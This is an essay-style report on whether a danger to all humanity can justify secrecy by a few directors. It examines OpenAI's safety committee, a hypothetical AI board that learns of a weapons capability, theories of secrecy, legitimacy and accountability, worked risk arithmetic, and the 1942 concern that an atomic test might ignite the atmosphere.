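# Can a risk to all humanity justify secret decisions by a few directors?

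## What is being asked, and what the words mean

A humanity-scale risk is a danger that could kill or permanently disempower a large part of humanity, or all of it. Nuclear war and engineered pandemics are familiar examples, and many researchers now add advanced artificial intelligence. Very small groups, such as ministers, scientific advisers or a company's board, have often made decisions about these dangers in private, with information the public did not have. Whether the size of the danger can justify that secrecy, and what could give such a group the right to decide for everyone else, are questions of political philosophy as much as of law.

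A mild version of this situation has already occurred at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, where a committee of directors can halt the release of an AI model on safety grounds. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that the committee had twice formally asked for a delay, and that its requests for more data had held a model back on many other occasions. The public does not know when or why the committee used this power, as the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out.

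In a harder case, seven directors of an AI company are told in a confidential briefing that testers have used an unreleased model to find a way to make something that could kill a large share of the people alive. The testers think a competitor is months away from the same result. The directors can shelve the model and keep quiet, or they can tell a government, the competitor or everyone. Going public could give the method to anyone who wants it. But if the directors keep quiet, the competitor gets no warning of the danger, and nobody outside the room can find out if the briefing was wrong. Billions of people have a stake in the choice but don't know it is being made.

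### What a board does, and for whom

A board of directors has final legal authority over a company or charity. The law of the US state of Delaware governs the structure of OpenAI and many other American companies. Under the Delaware Code's *Directors and Officers* chapter, a corporation's board manages its business or directs those who do. In practice, executives run the company day to day, while the board decides long-term plans and hires and fires the executives.

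Directors are fiduciaries, meaning the law requires them to act for someone else's benefit, normally that of the corporation and its stockholders. The State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way* describes two duties: loyalty, which rules out using the position for personal gain, and care, which requires directors to inform themselves and to question what management tells them. Under the "business judgment rule", a judge will not second-guess a decision that turned out badly if most of the directors had no conflict of interest and the board acted carefully and in good faith.

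Directors of a conventional Delaware company may weigh the interests of groups other than stockholders only so far as this serves the stockholders financially, according to the law firm Cooley's *Court Holds Revlon Duties Don't Apply to PBC in Change of Control* (2026). A conventional director who learned of a danger to the whole world would still have good grounds to act, since a catastrophe is bad for stockholders too, but would have to justify acting by the company's interests.

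Board meetings are private by default. Katz and McIntosh (2014), in *Boardroom Confidentiality Under Focus*, divide the information a board protects into commercially valuable information, inside information about finances and strategy, and the board's deliberations, including what directors think of one another. They argue for protecting deliberations because directors who expect their words to reach a newspaper will speak less candidly, and the company loses the benefit of their judgment. They cite William Ackman, a director of the retailer J.C. Penney, who in August 2013 gave the press two letters about the board's search for a chief executive. He resigned, his fund sold its shares and the share price fell steeply. Katz and McIntosh blame the leak, although the letters show that the board was already divided.

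The legal duty is less settled than the custom. *Maintaining Director Confidentiality* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2016) treats confidentiality as a plain fiduciary duty, whereas Katz and McIntosh think the law on it is unclear. For charities, Scovell found no court or legislature that had clearly declared such a duty, as she reports in *Disclosure of Confidential Information by Directors* (2006). She considers a director who loses a vote, believes the board has betrayed the charity's purpose, and goes to the press. That director can argue that the disclosure was an act of loyalty, and the argument is hard to refute when the organisation does not measure its interests in money. Scovell still concludes that boards need confidentiality, with narrow exceptions.

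### When the duty is to humanity

OpenAI wrote in its 2018 charter, "Our primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." Taken literally, this puts humanity in the place of stockholders, who can elect directors, remove them and sue them. Humanity has no vote and no standing to sue, and most people have never heard of the board. The directors also have no single opinion to consult, because people disagree about how much danger is worth accepting for how much benefit.

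Delaware law gives the public little oversight of directors' decisions. Since 2013 the state has offered the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit specified in its charter. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* chapter, directors owe no duty to any person on account of that person's interest in the public benefit. Only holders of at least 2% of the shares (or, in a listed company, of $2 million worth if that is less) may sue to enforce the balancing requirement. The company must report to its stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years, but it need not report to anyone else unless its own rules require it.

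Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came on 29 July 2026, in a dispute over financing. The court dismissed the stockholders' claims, as Simmerman, Greecher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*. Directors satisfy their duties if their decision is informed, disinterested and not so bad that no person of sound judgment would approve it. That gives a board wide discretion over safety decisions, whichever way it decides.

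Because a charity has no stockholders, Scovell observes, its board is the only significant legal check on management apart from regulators. The main regulator is the state attorney general, who represents the charity's beneficiaries. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), from the Delaware Department of Justice, identifies the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit as "all of humanity". One official, elected in a state of about a million people, therefore legally represents some eight billion. The arrangement is odd, but it let the office obtain, among other conditions, a requirement that directors of OpenAI's for-profit arm consider only the mission, and not the stockholders' money, on questions of safety and security.

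Latsonas (2026), in *The Punctilio of Humanity*, doubts that a duty this broad can bind anyone. This doubt seems right for courts. A judge can ask whether a man cheated his business partner, but almost any decision about AI can be defended as good for humanity on some theory. OpenAI's emphasis has also changed. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, does not mention a fiduciary duty to humanity, and argues that key decisions about AI should be made through democratic processes, not by AI labs alone. But the conditions Delaware obtained keep the older charter's principles in use.

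### Four things that may be secret

Suppose the seven directors shelve their model. "Secrecy" could then refer to any of the following:

- secret information: the method that the model produced;
- secret deliberation: what the directors said to one another, and who disagreed;
- a secret decision: the fact that they shelved the model;
- secret reasons: why they did it, when the world can see that the model never came out.

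Discussions, decisions and reasons can be kept secret separately. The justices of the US Supreme Court discuss cases in private, but they announce their decisions and normally publish their reasons. In November 2023, OpenAI's board announced that it was dismissing its chief executive, Sam Altman, but at the time it said little more than that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, a phrase Olson (2026) recalls in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending*. In the case of Kolter's two delays, outsiders now know of the decisions but not the reasons.

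The distinction matters because a justification for one kind of secrecy often fails to cover the others. Letting directors speak candidly is a reason to close the meeting, but not to hide what they decided. Fear of misuse is a reason to withhold a dangerous method, but a board could often do that and still announce that it had stopped something dangerous. Sometimes even the announcement would be a problem, because learning that something is possible is what would help a rival most.

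### Deep and shallow secrets

Secrets also differ in whether outsiders know they exist. The sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele drew this distinction in 1988 for private disputes, and the legal scholar David Pozen (2010), in *Deep Secrecy*, developed it for governments. Outsiders know that a shallow secret exists but don't know its content. The Supreme Court's conferences are an example, since everyone knows that the justices confer. The keepers of a deep secret hide its existence too. Pozen's main example is a CIA plot to assassinate a foreign prime minister that nobody except the agency and a few White House officials has any reason to suspect. People who know that a secret exists can ask about it, protest or investigate, which is impossible for those kept unaware of a deep secret. Deep secrets can be harmless, as with a surprise birthday party, but they leave outsiders wholly dependent on the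 keepers' good faith.

Most real secrets lie somewhere between the extremes, and Pozen places them by four measures. His assassination plot illustrates each.

| Measure | What makes the plot a shallower secret |
|---|---|
| How many people know | As the circle grows, so do the chances of a leak or an objection. |
| What sorts of people know | A few Justice Department lawyers join the CIA officers. Their job is to enforce the law, which forbids such killings, so they may try to stop it. |
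| How much they know | The president says publicly that he will remove the prime minister by any means necessary, and observers start to guess at the means. |
| How soon they know | Outsiders learn of the plot while someone can still call it off. News on the day after the killing comes too late. |

Pozen admits that, on the third measure, a secret's depth depends on how one describes it. Americans in the Second World War assumed that their government was developing weapons, but hardly any of them could have guessed at a nuclear one. The atomic bomb programme was therefore a shallow secret if described as weapons development and a deep one if described as the development of a nuclear weapon. The same difficulty arises with company boards. Anyone can read that OpenAI has a safety committee with the power to delay a model, but they can't tell from this that the committee has learned some particular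 thing this week. Kolter's testimony made the two delays shallower secrets, after the decisions were over.

Pozen's theory concerns governments, whose citizens can demand information because officials act in their name. A private company doesn't normally owe the public such information, but one that says it has a duty to humanity has invited the same demand, even if no court would enforce it.

### Legitimacy and accountability

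Legitimacy is the right to decide for others, which is different from deciding well. Suppose a chemist discovers poison in a town's reservoir, breaks into the pumping station at night and shuts off the water. She saves lives, but nobody gave her the authority to do it. A year later the elected council, which does have the right to decide, holds an open hearing, relies on a faulty test and votes to keep a contaminated well in use.

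People disagree about where the right comes from. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) defines a legitimate decision as one that its makers can justify with reasons accessible to the people it binds. On this view, keeping the reasons secret directly undermines legitimacy, while deliberating in private may be harmless. Someone who thinks legitimacy comes from lawful appointment will object less to secrecy, because voters can knowingly appoint people to keep secrets for them. Neither view does much to support a company board whose decision binds people who never appointed it and cannot hear its reasons.

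Accountability means having to explain a decision to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. The standard analysis is by Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, who describes a relationship between an actor and a "forum". It has three conditions:

1. Information: the actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum.
2. Debate: the forum can question the actor, about the conduct and about the explanation.
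3. Judgment: the forum can pass a verdict, and the actor may face consequences.

The consequences can be informal, such as public disgrace, but Bovens insists that they be possible, because otherwise the actor is only sharing information. The chemist could meet all three conditions by going to the council in the morning, answering its questions and standing trial for the break-in. She would then be accountable for something she had no right to do.

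Bovens's forum can be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a single superior, as well as the public. A group could therefore keep a secret from nearly everyone and still be accountable to the few people with a right to know it. Openness alone does not make a group accountable. A company may publish thousands of pages and still answer to nobody if no one in particular has the task of judging them and the power to respond.

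Bovens's account fits humanity-scale risks badly in one respect. Accountability in his sense mostly comes after the fact, and it makes ordinary officials careful because they know they may have to answer for their decisions. A mistake that kills everyone leaves no forum to answer to, so for these risks the check has to operate while the decision is still open. Bovens allows for this, because he counts a forum's power to veto a decision among the possible consequences.

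### The eight cases

This report applies the same six tests to each of eight cases. The tests are necessity, authorisation, outside check, dissent, record and expiry, and removal. The first atomic bomb test, prepared between 1942 and 1945, is the closest historical match to the seven directors, because scientists on a secret project had to judge whether the explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. In 1947 Britain's elected government, whose right to govern nobody doubted, decided to build its own bomb and hid the decision from Parliament and most of the cabinet. In the secret missile trade of 1962, President Kennedy privately agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey as the Soviet Union removed its own from Cuba. This may be the best example of secrecy that made the world safer.

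The dispute over the bird flu papers of 2011 and 2012 was only about information. Researchers had made a deadly virus spread between ferrets, and people argued, largely in public, about whether to publish the methods. The case of American surveillance involves judges and members of Congress who are cleared to see state secrets, so it tests whether a small forum can stand in for the public.

The other three cases are about AI. The first is OpenAI's dismissal of Altman, a rare instance of a board with a professed duty to humanity using its greatest power. He returned after a staff revolt. The second is the current arrangements at OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, which show who could stop a dangerous release. The third is the secret development of superhuman AI by a company or a government, the only case that lies mostly in the future. It belongs here because secrecy could itself create the danger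 by letting a few people gain power that nobody outside could ever take back.

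## The arguments about secrecy, and the tests they yield

The seven directors who shelve a dangerous model can argue for keeping quiet because the information they would disclose is itself dangerous. In *Information Hazards*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2011) defines an information hazard as any risk that spreading true information will cause harm or help someone to cause it. A data hazard comes from specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus. An idea hazard can arise without specifics, since a capable team that learns an atomic bomb is possible can work out the details for itself. Bostrom also describes attention hazards, which arise even when the facts are already published. Someone who wants to kill a lot of people has many methods to consider, and a public warning about one of them shortens the search.

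How much the directors should hide depends on the kind of hazard. A data hazard gives them reason to withhold only the method, and an idea hazard to keep any announcement vague too. If the danger is in drawing attention, even a vague announcement from a well-known company could help the wrong people, so the directors have a reason to keep a deep secret, meaning one that outsiders don't suspect exists.

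Disclosure is also hard to undo. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, imagine scientists working on an HIV vaccine who accidentally create an airborne form of the virus. Most of the team think it too risky to publish, but one member mentions the discovery at a conference, and the details soon spread widely. Had the team all stayed silent, they could still have disclosed it later. This favours silence when the directors are unsure, as long as waiting would do little harm. Waiting may do more harm if a competitor is months away from the same discovery.

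Bostrom does not conclude that secrecy is usually right. Attempts to suppress an idea can advertise it. In the 1980s, Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by a former intelligence officer, and the attempt made it a bestseller. Bostrom also warns that restrictions on information have often served special interests, and quotes the physicist Arthur Kantrowitz's remark that many insiders owe their power chiefly to their access to secrets. He suggests that it is sometimes better to put less effort into discovering the dangerous information.

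### Emergencies

Some decisions can't wait for consultation. John Locke made the classic argument in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689), where he defended "prerogative", a ruler's power to act for the public good without the law's permission, and sometimes against the law. He thought that legislatures are too large to move quickly and that no law can foresee everything. In his example, pulling down an innocent man's house is normally a crime, but it may be right if the house next door is burning and the gap will stop the flames.

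This excuses acting without asking, but it gives much weaker support for secrecy, because emergencies end. The owner of the demolished house can see that it is gone and can demand the reason the next morning. If directors have six hours to decide whether to shut down a model, they have a good reason to consult nobody during those hours, but the deadline gives them no reason to stay silent for the following year. Locke also admitted that when a ruler and the people disagree about whether the power served the public good, no judge on earth can settle the dispute.

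Dorota Mokrosinska, a philosopher at Leiden University, doubts that necessity can give anyone the authority to keep secrets. In *Secrecy, Democracy, Necessity* (Blog of the APA, 2026), she criticizes threshold deontology, the view that duties such as accountability hold until the danger reaches a certain level, after which consequences determine what is right. Nobody can list every emergency in advance, so when an unforeseen threat arrives, officials can argue that the threshold should be lower this time, and they can argue the same for the next threat. She cites a parallel argument about emergency laws by the legal scholar Mark Tushnet, that if a crisis can justify setting aside the rules that define a crisis, the power has no limit.

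Mokrosinska doesn't think this rules out every secret. Following the philosopher David Owen, she distinguishes justifying an act, which requires reasons available beforehand, from vindicating it, which means that those who did it have, all things considered, no reason to regret it. For example, the chemist who broke into a pumping station to shut off poisoned water still committed a wrong, but the town is glad she did it.

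However, vindication is a poor guide for risks to all humanity. If a group gambles with everyone's lives and wins, most people will have little to regret even if the gamble was reckless, and if it loses, there may be nobody left to regret it.

### Candour behind closed doors

Closed meetings may also produce better decisions. The political philosopher Brian Kogelmann argues in *Open versus Closed Deliberation* (2021) that legislators deliberate best in private. Voters dislike politicians who change position, so a legislator who hears a good argument in public has a reason to ignore it. In private she can change her position, and the public sees only the result. Kogelmann's example is the convention that wrote the US Constitution. James Madison, a delegate, said the convention would never have adopted a constitution if its debates had been public (cited in Mokrosinska 2018, *Why states have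 no right to privacy*).

Jimmy Alfonso Licon, who discusses Kogelmann's book for the Independent Institute, adds that privacy lets politicians take criticism from determined opponents, who are most likely to find the flaws in a proposal. He extends the argument to experts, drawing on the philosophers Onora O'Neill and C. Thi Nguyen. O'Neill thinks people who expect everything they write to become public will write less honestly. Nguyen observes that experts rely on trained intuitions they often can't put into words, so an expert who may act only on reasons the public can follow will make less use of her expertise. For example, a safety tester who has worked with a model for months may be right to distrust it well before she can prove that she is right.

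Kogelmann defends secret deliberation with public decisions. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, he explains that citizens would still learn which bills passed and by how many votes, but not how each legislator voted, and much of the debate would take place in private. His case also depends on accountability to outsiders and on a particular way of choosing the members. It therefore doesn't support a company board that picks its own members and announces nothing.

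Governments stretch the argument from candour to cover their most important discussions. British ministers refused to release the minutes of March 2003 Cabinet meetings about military action in Iraq. The Attorney General argued that ministers most need privacy to challenge each other when the issue is most sensitive. By that reasoning, the more a decision matters, the less the public may know about how ministers reached it. As the Blog of the APA recounts, the Information Commissioner complained that the most significant Cabinet discussions would always be the "exceptional case" in which ministers could block release.

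### Acts that are right only if nobody knows

The most radical defence of secrecy comes from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness overall. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick argued that it can be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to do openly, because openness changes the consequences. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Publicity* (2005) explains this with his comparison of celibacy and lying, either of which would be a disaster if everyone practised it. Telling people that they may stay celibate does no harm, since most don't want to. But telling people that they may lie when it does some good would weaken the feeling against lying, and too many would lie. A utilitarian might therefore tell a useful lie and keep quiet about the rule that allowed it. Sidgwick concluded that the doctrine that secrecy can make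 an act right should itself be kept fairly secret.

Cholbi (2020), in *What's Wrong with Esoteric Morality*, defines an esoteric moral theory as one that, if true, gives some people sufficient reason not to believe it or rely on it. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer (2010), in *Secrecy in consequentialism*, defend such a theory and accept one of its most uncomfortable results. They consider a surgeon who could let a patient die during a delicate brain operation, without anyone suspecting her, and use the organs to save four others. They hold that killing the patient would be right, but only if the surgeon can expect perfect secrecy, and that nobody should recommend it. They add that some people know better than others what is right, and that different groups may need different moral codes.

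A board that has never read Sidgwick could reason the same way. Suppose the directors believe that news of their discovery would start a panic, or that a government would seize the model and misuse it. They decide that hiding the danger is right because they are sure they can hide it. But employees can resign and reveal the secret. If the deception comes out, people will be slower to believe the company's next warning, which may be more important.

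People who know that someone approves of deception have reason to distrust him, even if they never catch him deceiving anyone. Bet On It's *Singer and the Noble Lie*, a hostile blog post that quotes the surgeon passage at length, infers that Singer's public views on charity are milder than his real ones. The inference may well be unfair, but Singer can't settle the matter by denying it, because he defends esoteric morality. Directors who had endorsed lying for the greater good would have the same problem when they announced that their latest model was safe.

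### Could the policy survive publication?

Immanuel Kant took almost the opposite view to Sidgwick's. His publicity principle, from *Perpetual Peace* (1795), is that a policy affecting other people's rights is wrong if making it public would defeat it. One of his examples is a large state that wants to absorb a small neighbour whose territory divides its own. It can't announce this policy, because small states would unite against it and other powers would compete for the territory. Kant took this as a sign that the policy is unjust.

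The principle permits more secrecy than one might expect, because a policy must be fit to publish but need not be published. A policy that passes may still be wrong for other reasons. The result also depends on how generally one states the policy, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. Police who announce the date of a raid on the mafia will find an empty house, yet the raid isn't unjust. They could still publish a rule that police may keep the dates of raids secret. But almost any policy passes if it is worded generally enough. Power also distorts the result, since a dictator strong enough to ignore resistance can announce any policy he likes.

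The legal philosopher David Luban suggests amending the principle. If publishing a policy would defeat it, this would count against the policy only when people would resist it at least partly for morally good reasons. Under the amended principle, the seven directors could withhold methods of mass killing, because the people this frustrates are would-be killers, but they could not hide dangers that might lead a government to regulate their organization, because voters and legislators would rightly resist that.

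In *Publicity in morality*, a reply to de Lazari-Radek and Singer, Brad Hooker (2010) makes the related demand that moral rules be fit to teach, to acknowledge in public and to use in justifying one's behaviour to others. The surgeon's rule fails all three tests. De Lazari-Radek and Singer would answer that they never meant it for teaching, so the dispute is about whether morality must be something people can share. That question is harder to leave open for a board that says it acts on humanity's behalf than for a private individual, because acting on someone's behalf normally involves being able to explain yourself to them.

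### Rule by those who know better

Bernard Williams called Sidgwick's position "Government House utilitarianism", after the official residences of British colonial governors. An enlightened few work out what is best, and everyone else follows simpler rules without knowing the real reasons for them. Williams was criticising how such a society treats people. Even if its rulers are kind, they manage the population instead of reasoning with it, and people can't challenge reasons they haven't heard. Luban thinks that Sidgwick's wish to hide the arrangement itself makes it worse, and calls the result "conspiratorial utilitarianism".

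A defender of secrecy can reply that an unattractive arrangement might still save the most lives. The American political scientist Robert Dahl answered this by disputing that the few know better than the public. In *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) he used the word guardianship for rule by a few who supposedly know better, an idea he traced to Plato. He argued that Americans had in effect handed nuclear policy to guardians without ever deciding to. The usual excuse was that the subject is too technical for voters. Dahl replied that such decisions need moral judgement as well as technical knowledge, and that physicists and strategists have no special skill in deciding how much risk of mass death a political aim is worth. He also did not think anyone could count on guardians to keep using their power for the public's good.

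A tester can tell the seven directors how often the model produced a working weapon. But testing cannot show whether faster medical research justifies a small chance of catastrophe, and the directors have no better claim to answer that question than anyone else. Dahl's argument is much weaker against narrow technical secrets, since voters can debate whether to build hydrogen bombs without knowing how to make them.

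According to Bostrom and colleagues, staff at the American magazine *The Progressive* believed in the late 1970s that secrecy let a security elite set nuclear policy without public scrutiny, a complaint much like Dahl's. So they pieced together how the hydrogen bomb works and published it, accepting that this might help countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build one. Their complaint was reasonable, but they published the part of the secret that was least useful to the public.

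John Stuart Mill's opposition to the secret ballot is another argument against guardians. Mill regarded a vote as a trust, which people should use for the public good and in view of the public, including those who couldn't vote, such as the women of his time. Directors who decide about a risk to all humanity are like a handful of voters in a country where nobody else has the vote. Mill made an exception where publicity would expose voters to bullying by the powerful, and Jeremy Bentham thought secrecy was generally suitable in elections for this kind of reason. The exception suggests a sensible compromise for boards. If investors might punish directors for their votes, a board could hide how each director voted but announce what it decided.

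### Agreeing to secrets in advance

In *Democratic Secrecy* (1999), the American political theorist Dennis Thompson argued that a secret is acceptable in a democracy only if citizens can deliberate about the practice of keeping secrets of that kind. He called this "second-order publicity about first-order secrecy". Officials must admit that they keep such secrets, give their reasons in general terms, and explain how they decide what to hide. For instance, a law could let AI companies withhold methods of making weapons, provided that they report each one to a named regulator. Citizens could debate that law without learning the methods.

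Mokrosinska agrees that democracies may keep such secrets but thinks Thompson misunderstands why. He argues that citizens can't authorise what they don't know about, and he wants publicity about the practice to make up for the missing consent. Mokrosinska doesn't think any consent is missing. In her view, citizens have a duty to obey a democratic government's laws because of how the laws were made, whether or not they agree with the content. They authorise the government to decide within certain limits, and they can do that without knowing each decision. Similarly, someone who asks a friend to plan a surprise party gives the friend a right to hide the plans.

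Accountability is a separate problem. Mokrosinska thinks Thompson's idea helps with it but falls short, because people who approve of a general policy may still object to what officials do under it. In *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) she discusses two further checks. Governments can release records once they are no longer sensitive, although this comes too late to prevent much harm. They can also show current secrets to a committee of legislators or judges. Such a committee can act quickly, but it works in private, may be too friendly to the officials it oversees, and depends on them for evidence. She suggests giving opposition parties seats on it and letting one committee pass its concerns to another.

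Her defence covers only shallow secrets, those that outsiders know exist. When a government marks a file "classified", it tells citizens to leave the file alone, and that instruction can bind them. If it hides the file's existence, it gives them no instruction to obey.

Both arguments assume that the public has given someone power, so neither currently applies to a company board. Thompson's argument would require public rules about what the directors may keep secret. A legislature could set those rules, which would change the directors' position considerably, even if every dangerous method stayed secret.

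### What larger stakes change

Defenders of secrecy often appeal to the size of the danger. According to the Blog of the APA, Gabriel Schoenfeld defends the secrecy around the American atomic bomb programme on the ground that self-preservation is a democracy's most fundamental business. But even with billions of lives at stake, a slim chance that secrecy helps isn't enough to justify it. This report's own calculation, below, shows why. Its figures are illustrative because nobody has measured these risks.

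Suppose disclosing the directors' discovery would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, because someone might misuse it. Suppose also that deciding in secret would add 2 points, because the directors would make errors that outsiders could have caught.

| Lives at stake | Expected deaths from disclosure | Expected deaths from closed deciding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 5,000 | 20,000 |
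| 100 million | 500,000 | 2 million |
| 8 billion | 40 million | 160 million |

Deciding in secret is four times as deadly as disclosure in every row. If *N* is the number of lives at stake, *d* the risk from disclosure and *e* the risk from closed-door error, secrecy saves lives only when *d* × *N* is greater than *e* × *N*. *N* cancels, so secrecy leads to more deaths whenever *e* is greater than *d*, however many lives are at stake.

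Larger stakes do matter when secrecy does a harm that stays the same size. If the figures were reversed, so that disclosure added 2 points and closed deciding added 0.5, secrecy would lower the risk by 1.5 points. Suppose it also broke a rule requiring the directors to inform a regulator, and that this breach was as bad as 10,000 deaths. With 100,000 lives at stake, secrecy would save an expected 1,500, too few to justify the breach. The two sides would balance at about 667,000 lives. With 8 billion at stake, secrecy would save an expected 120 million, which far outweighs the breach. So a large enough danger can excuse a broken procedure, provided that secrecy reduces the danger.

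The same reasoning can count against secrecy. A company's interest in protecting a valuable product or avoiding embarrassment doesn't grow with the size of the risk, so beside a risk to all humanity it becomes as trivial as the broken rule.

The number of lives cancels out only if both kinds of mistake threaten the same number of people. A leaked method might let a terrorist kill a million people, while a mistake made in secret about an AI that nobody can control might kill everyone. The harm from a breach of procedure may not be fixed either, if each breach makes the next easier, as Mokrosinska fears.

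A more serious difficulty is that insiders usually estimate *d* and *e* themselves. They can easily imagine a leak because they handle the dangerous material every day, but their own mistakes are harder to see, since they would have corrected any they had noticed. Even honest insiders will therefore tend to overrate the case for secrecy.

There are also options between full secrecy and full disclosure. Suppose that disclosure would add 3 points of risk and deciding in secret would add 2 through error. Showing everything to a few trusted outsiders might add 0.1 points through leaks but cut the risk from error to 1 point. The total, 1.1 points, is lower than for either secrecy or disclosure.

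### Five directors and one briefing

How often a closed group makes mistakes depends partly on where its members get their information. The Marquis de Condorcet showed in 1785 that if the members of a group are each more likely to be right than wrong, and their errors are independent, a majority vote is more reliable than a single member. Take five directors who are each right 70% of the time. The chance that at least three of them are right is

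10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.84, or 84%.

If fifteen directors judge independently and each is right 70% of the time, their majority is right 95% of the time. But suppose five directors all rely on the same briefing from management, which is right 70% of the time. They vote together, so their majority is right no more often than one director alone. They may still feel very sure of themselves, because a unanimous vote by five independent directors of this quality would be right about 99% of the time.

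Real boards fall somewhere between these extremes, and secrecy moves them closer to the shared briefing because fewer people can bring in evidence from elsewhere. Voting can also make decisions worse. If a financial interest in releasing the model biases directors so much that each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of five will be right only 32% of the time.

Another problem is that a mistake becomes more likely as more groups are able to act alone. Suppose five companies hold similar dangerous models, that releasing one would be a mistake, and that each company independently has a 10% chance of wrongly deciding to release. The chance that all five hold back is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is 41%. With twenty companies, it is 88%. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. It arises in their model even though no group is selfish or biased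 towards acting, because the most optimistic group decides for everyone.

The curse is a reason to keep a dangerous secret within a small circle, since each extra person who knows it might wrongly publish it. It is also a reason for groups not to hide from one another, because groups that don't know of each other can't pool their evidence or take a vote. In 1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to suspend recombinant DNA research, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They could hardly have arranged this pause if they had been working in secret. It held until the Asilomar conference of February 1975, which produced guidelines for resuming the work.

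As a remedy, Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", under which people who could act alone become more reluctant to do so. These people could hold a majority vote or, if they can't communicate, each imagine how the vote would go. In one version of the model with four groups, each group should act only if its estimate of the benefit is at least as large as the typical error in that estimate. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that those able to act may be the wrong people to vote. Two companies could outvote a third in favour of something that millions of affected people oppose.

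Bostrom and colleagues also consider Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War although most colleagues with access to them presumably opposed doing so. The forum post *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* emphasises their admission that history does not clearly favour conformity. They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones, and that a vote including outsiders might have backed Ellsberg. His case also differs from those that worry them most, because he told Americans about their own government's war and did not teach anyone to build a weapon. Conformity makes more sense as a rule for deciding whether to release a dangerous model than for deciding whether to reveal that directors have hidden one.

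The arithmetic of the curse also applies to vetoes. If five reviewers can each block a decision, and each wrongly objects to a good one 10% of the time, they will block 41% of good decisions. This is an argument for having one or two well-informed outside checks rather than many.

### Six questions for any secret decision

Together, the arguments on both sides yield six tests:

1. Necessity: would openness add to the danger?
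2. Authorisation: did an accountable body approve this kind of secrecy in advance?
3. Outside check: could anyone outside the group see everything and stop it?
4. Dissent: were known objectors in the room?
5. Record and expiry: did the group write down its reasons, with a date for release?
6. Removal: could anyone reverse the decision and replace the people who made it?

The tests are mainly about legitimacy and accountability, so a group that passes all six can still decide badly.

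The first test is necessity, because the danger cannot justify secrecy that does nothing to reduce it. As the arithmetic shows, the number of lives at stake does not establish that secrecy is necessary. The group has to explain how disclosure would make the catastrophe more likely, separately for the information, the discussion, the decision and the reasons.

The test of authorisation uses Thompson and Mokrosinska's idea that people can agree to a kind of secret without knowing the secret itself. The approval has to come from a body that answers to the public, such as a legislature, because a board that relies on its own charter is authorising itself. A legislature can often give this approval before an emergency. Many governments have done so for the kind of fire Locke describes, by giving firefighters legal power to damage property.

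An outside check is the best protection against insiders who underestimate their own errors. Bostrom similarly argues that less partial outsiders should help decide which research to restrict, because scientists tend to think their own field deserves support. The outsider needs to see everything, since a reviewer who sees only what management selects relies on the same briefing as the directors. The outsider also needs the power to stop the decision, because a critical report afterwards may come too late.

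The test of dissent follows from Condorcet's requirement of independent errors and from Licon's point that opponents find flaws that supporters miss. It requires people who were already known to disagree, because a director asked to play devil's advocate will usually know only the objections that the others have thought of. The objectors don't have to win. If the argument from candour is right, they will be most useful in a closed meeting, where others can concede without embarrassment.

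A written record lets later generations judge whether a secret was worth keeping. It may also improve the decision at the time. The legal scholar Ashley Deeks has argued that giving reasons disciplines officials even when the reasons stay secret. The release date matters because people who keep a secret seldom think it is time to reveal it. Some information, such as a working method for making a plague, will still be dangerous when the date arrives. Somebody outside the group should decide whether to keep it secret for longer, and the rest of the record can be released on time.

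Removal is the answer to Dahl's worry that guardians may not stay good. Outsiders need to be able both to replace the directors and to reverse their decisions. Replacing the directors does not help if they have already released something that nobody can recall, and reversing a decision does little if the same people can make it again. The worst failure is entrenchment, in which a group's power becomes so secure that nobody outside the group can remove or correct it. Such a group can ignore its outside reviewer, dismiss its objectors and postpone the release of its records indefinitely.

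## The first atomic bomb test, 1942 to 1945

In July 1942 a small group of physicists met in Berkeley, California, to work out how to build an atomic bomb, and one of them asked whether it might set fire to the atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, led the meeting. According to *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023), the others included Hans Bethe, Edward Teller, Emil Konopinski and Robert Serber.

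The bomb they were planning would get its energy from fission, the splitting of heavy atoms. Teller was more interested in fusion, the joining of light atoms. The year before, Enrico Fermi had suggested that a fission explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. But air and seawater also contain light atoms. If the bomb fused the nitrogen in the air around it, and this released enough heat to fuse the nitrogen further out, the reaction might spread around the planet.

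Oppenheimer took this seriously enough to cross the country by train to see Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was on holiday at a lake in Michigan. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, date the visit to the summer of 1942. The science magazine Nautilus puts it a year later, but the earlier date fits the Berkeley meeting better. Compton later said it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". But the Nazis might be building their own bomb, so the two men decided to carry on and calculate the danger as they went.

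Bethe thought the trip unnecessary. He told an interviewer in 1982 that he "didn't believe it from the first minute", and he found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculations.

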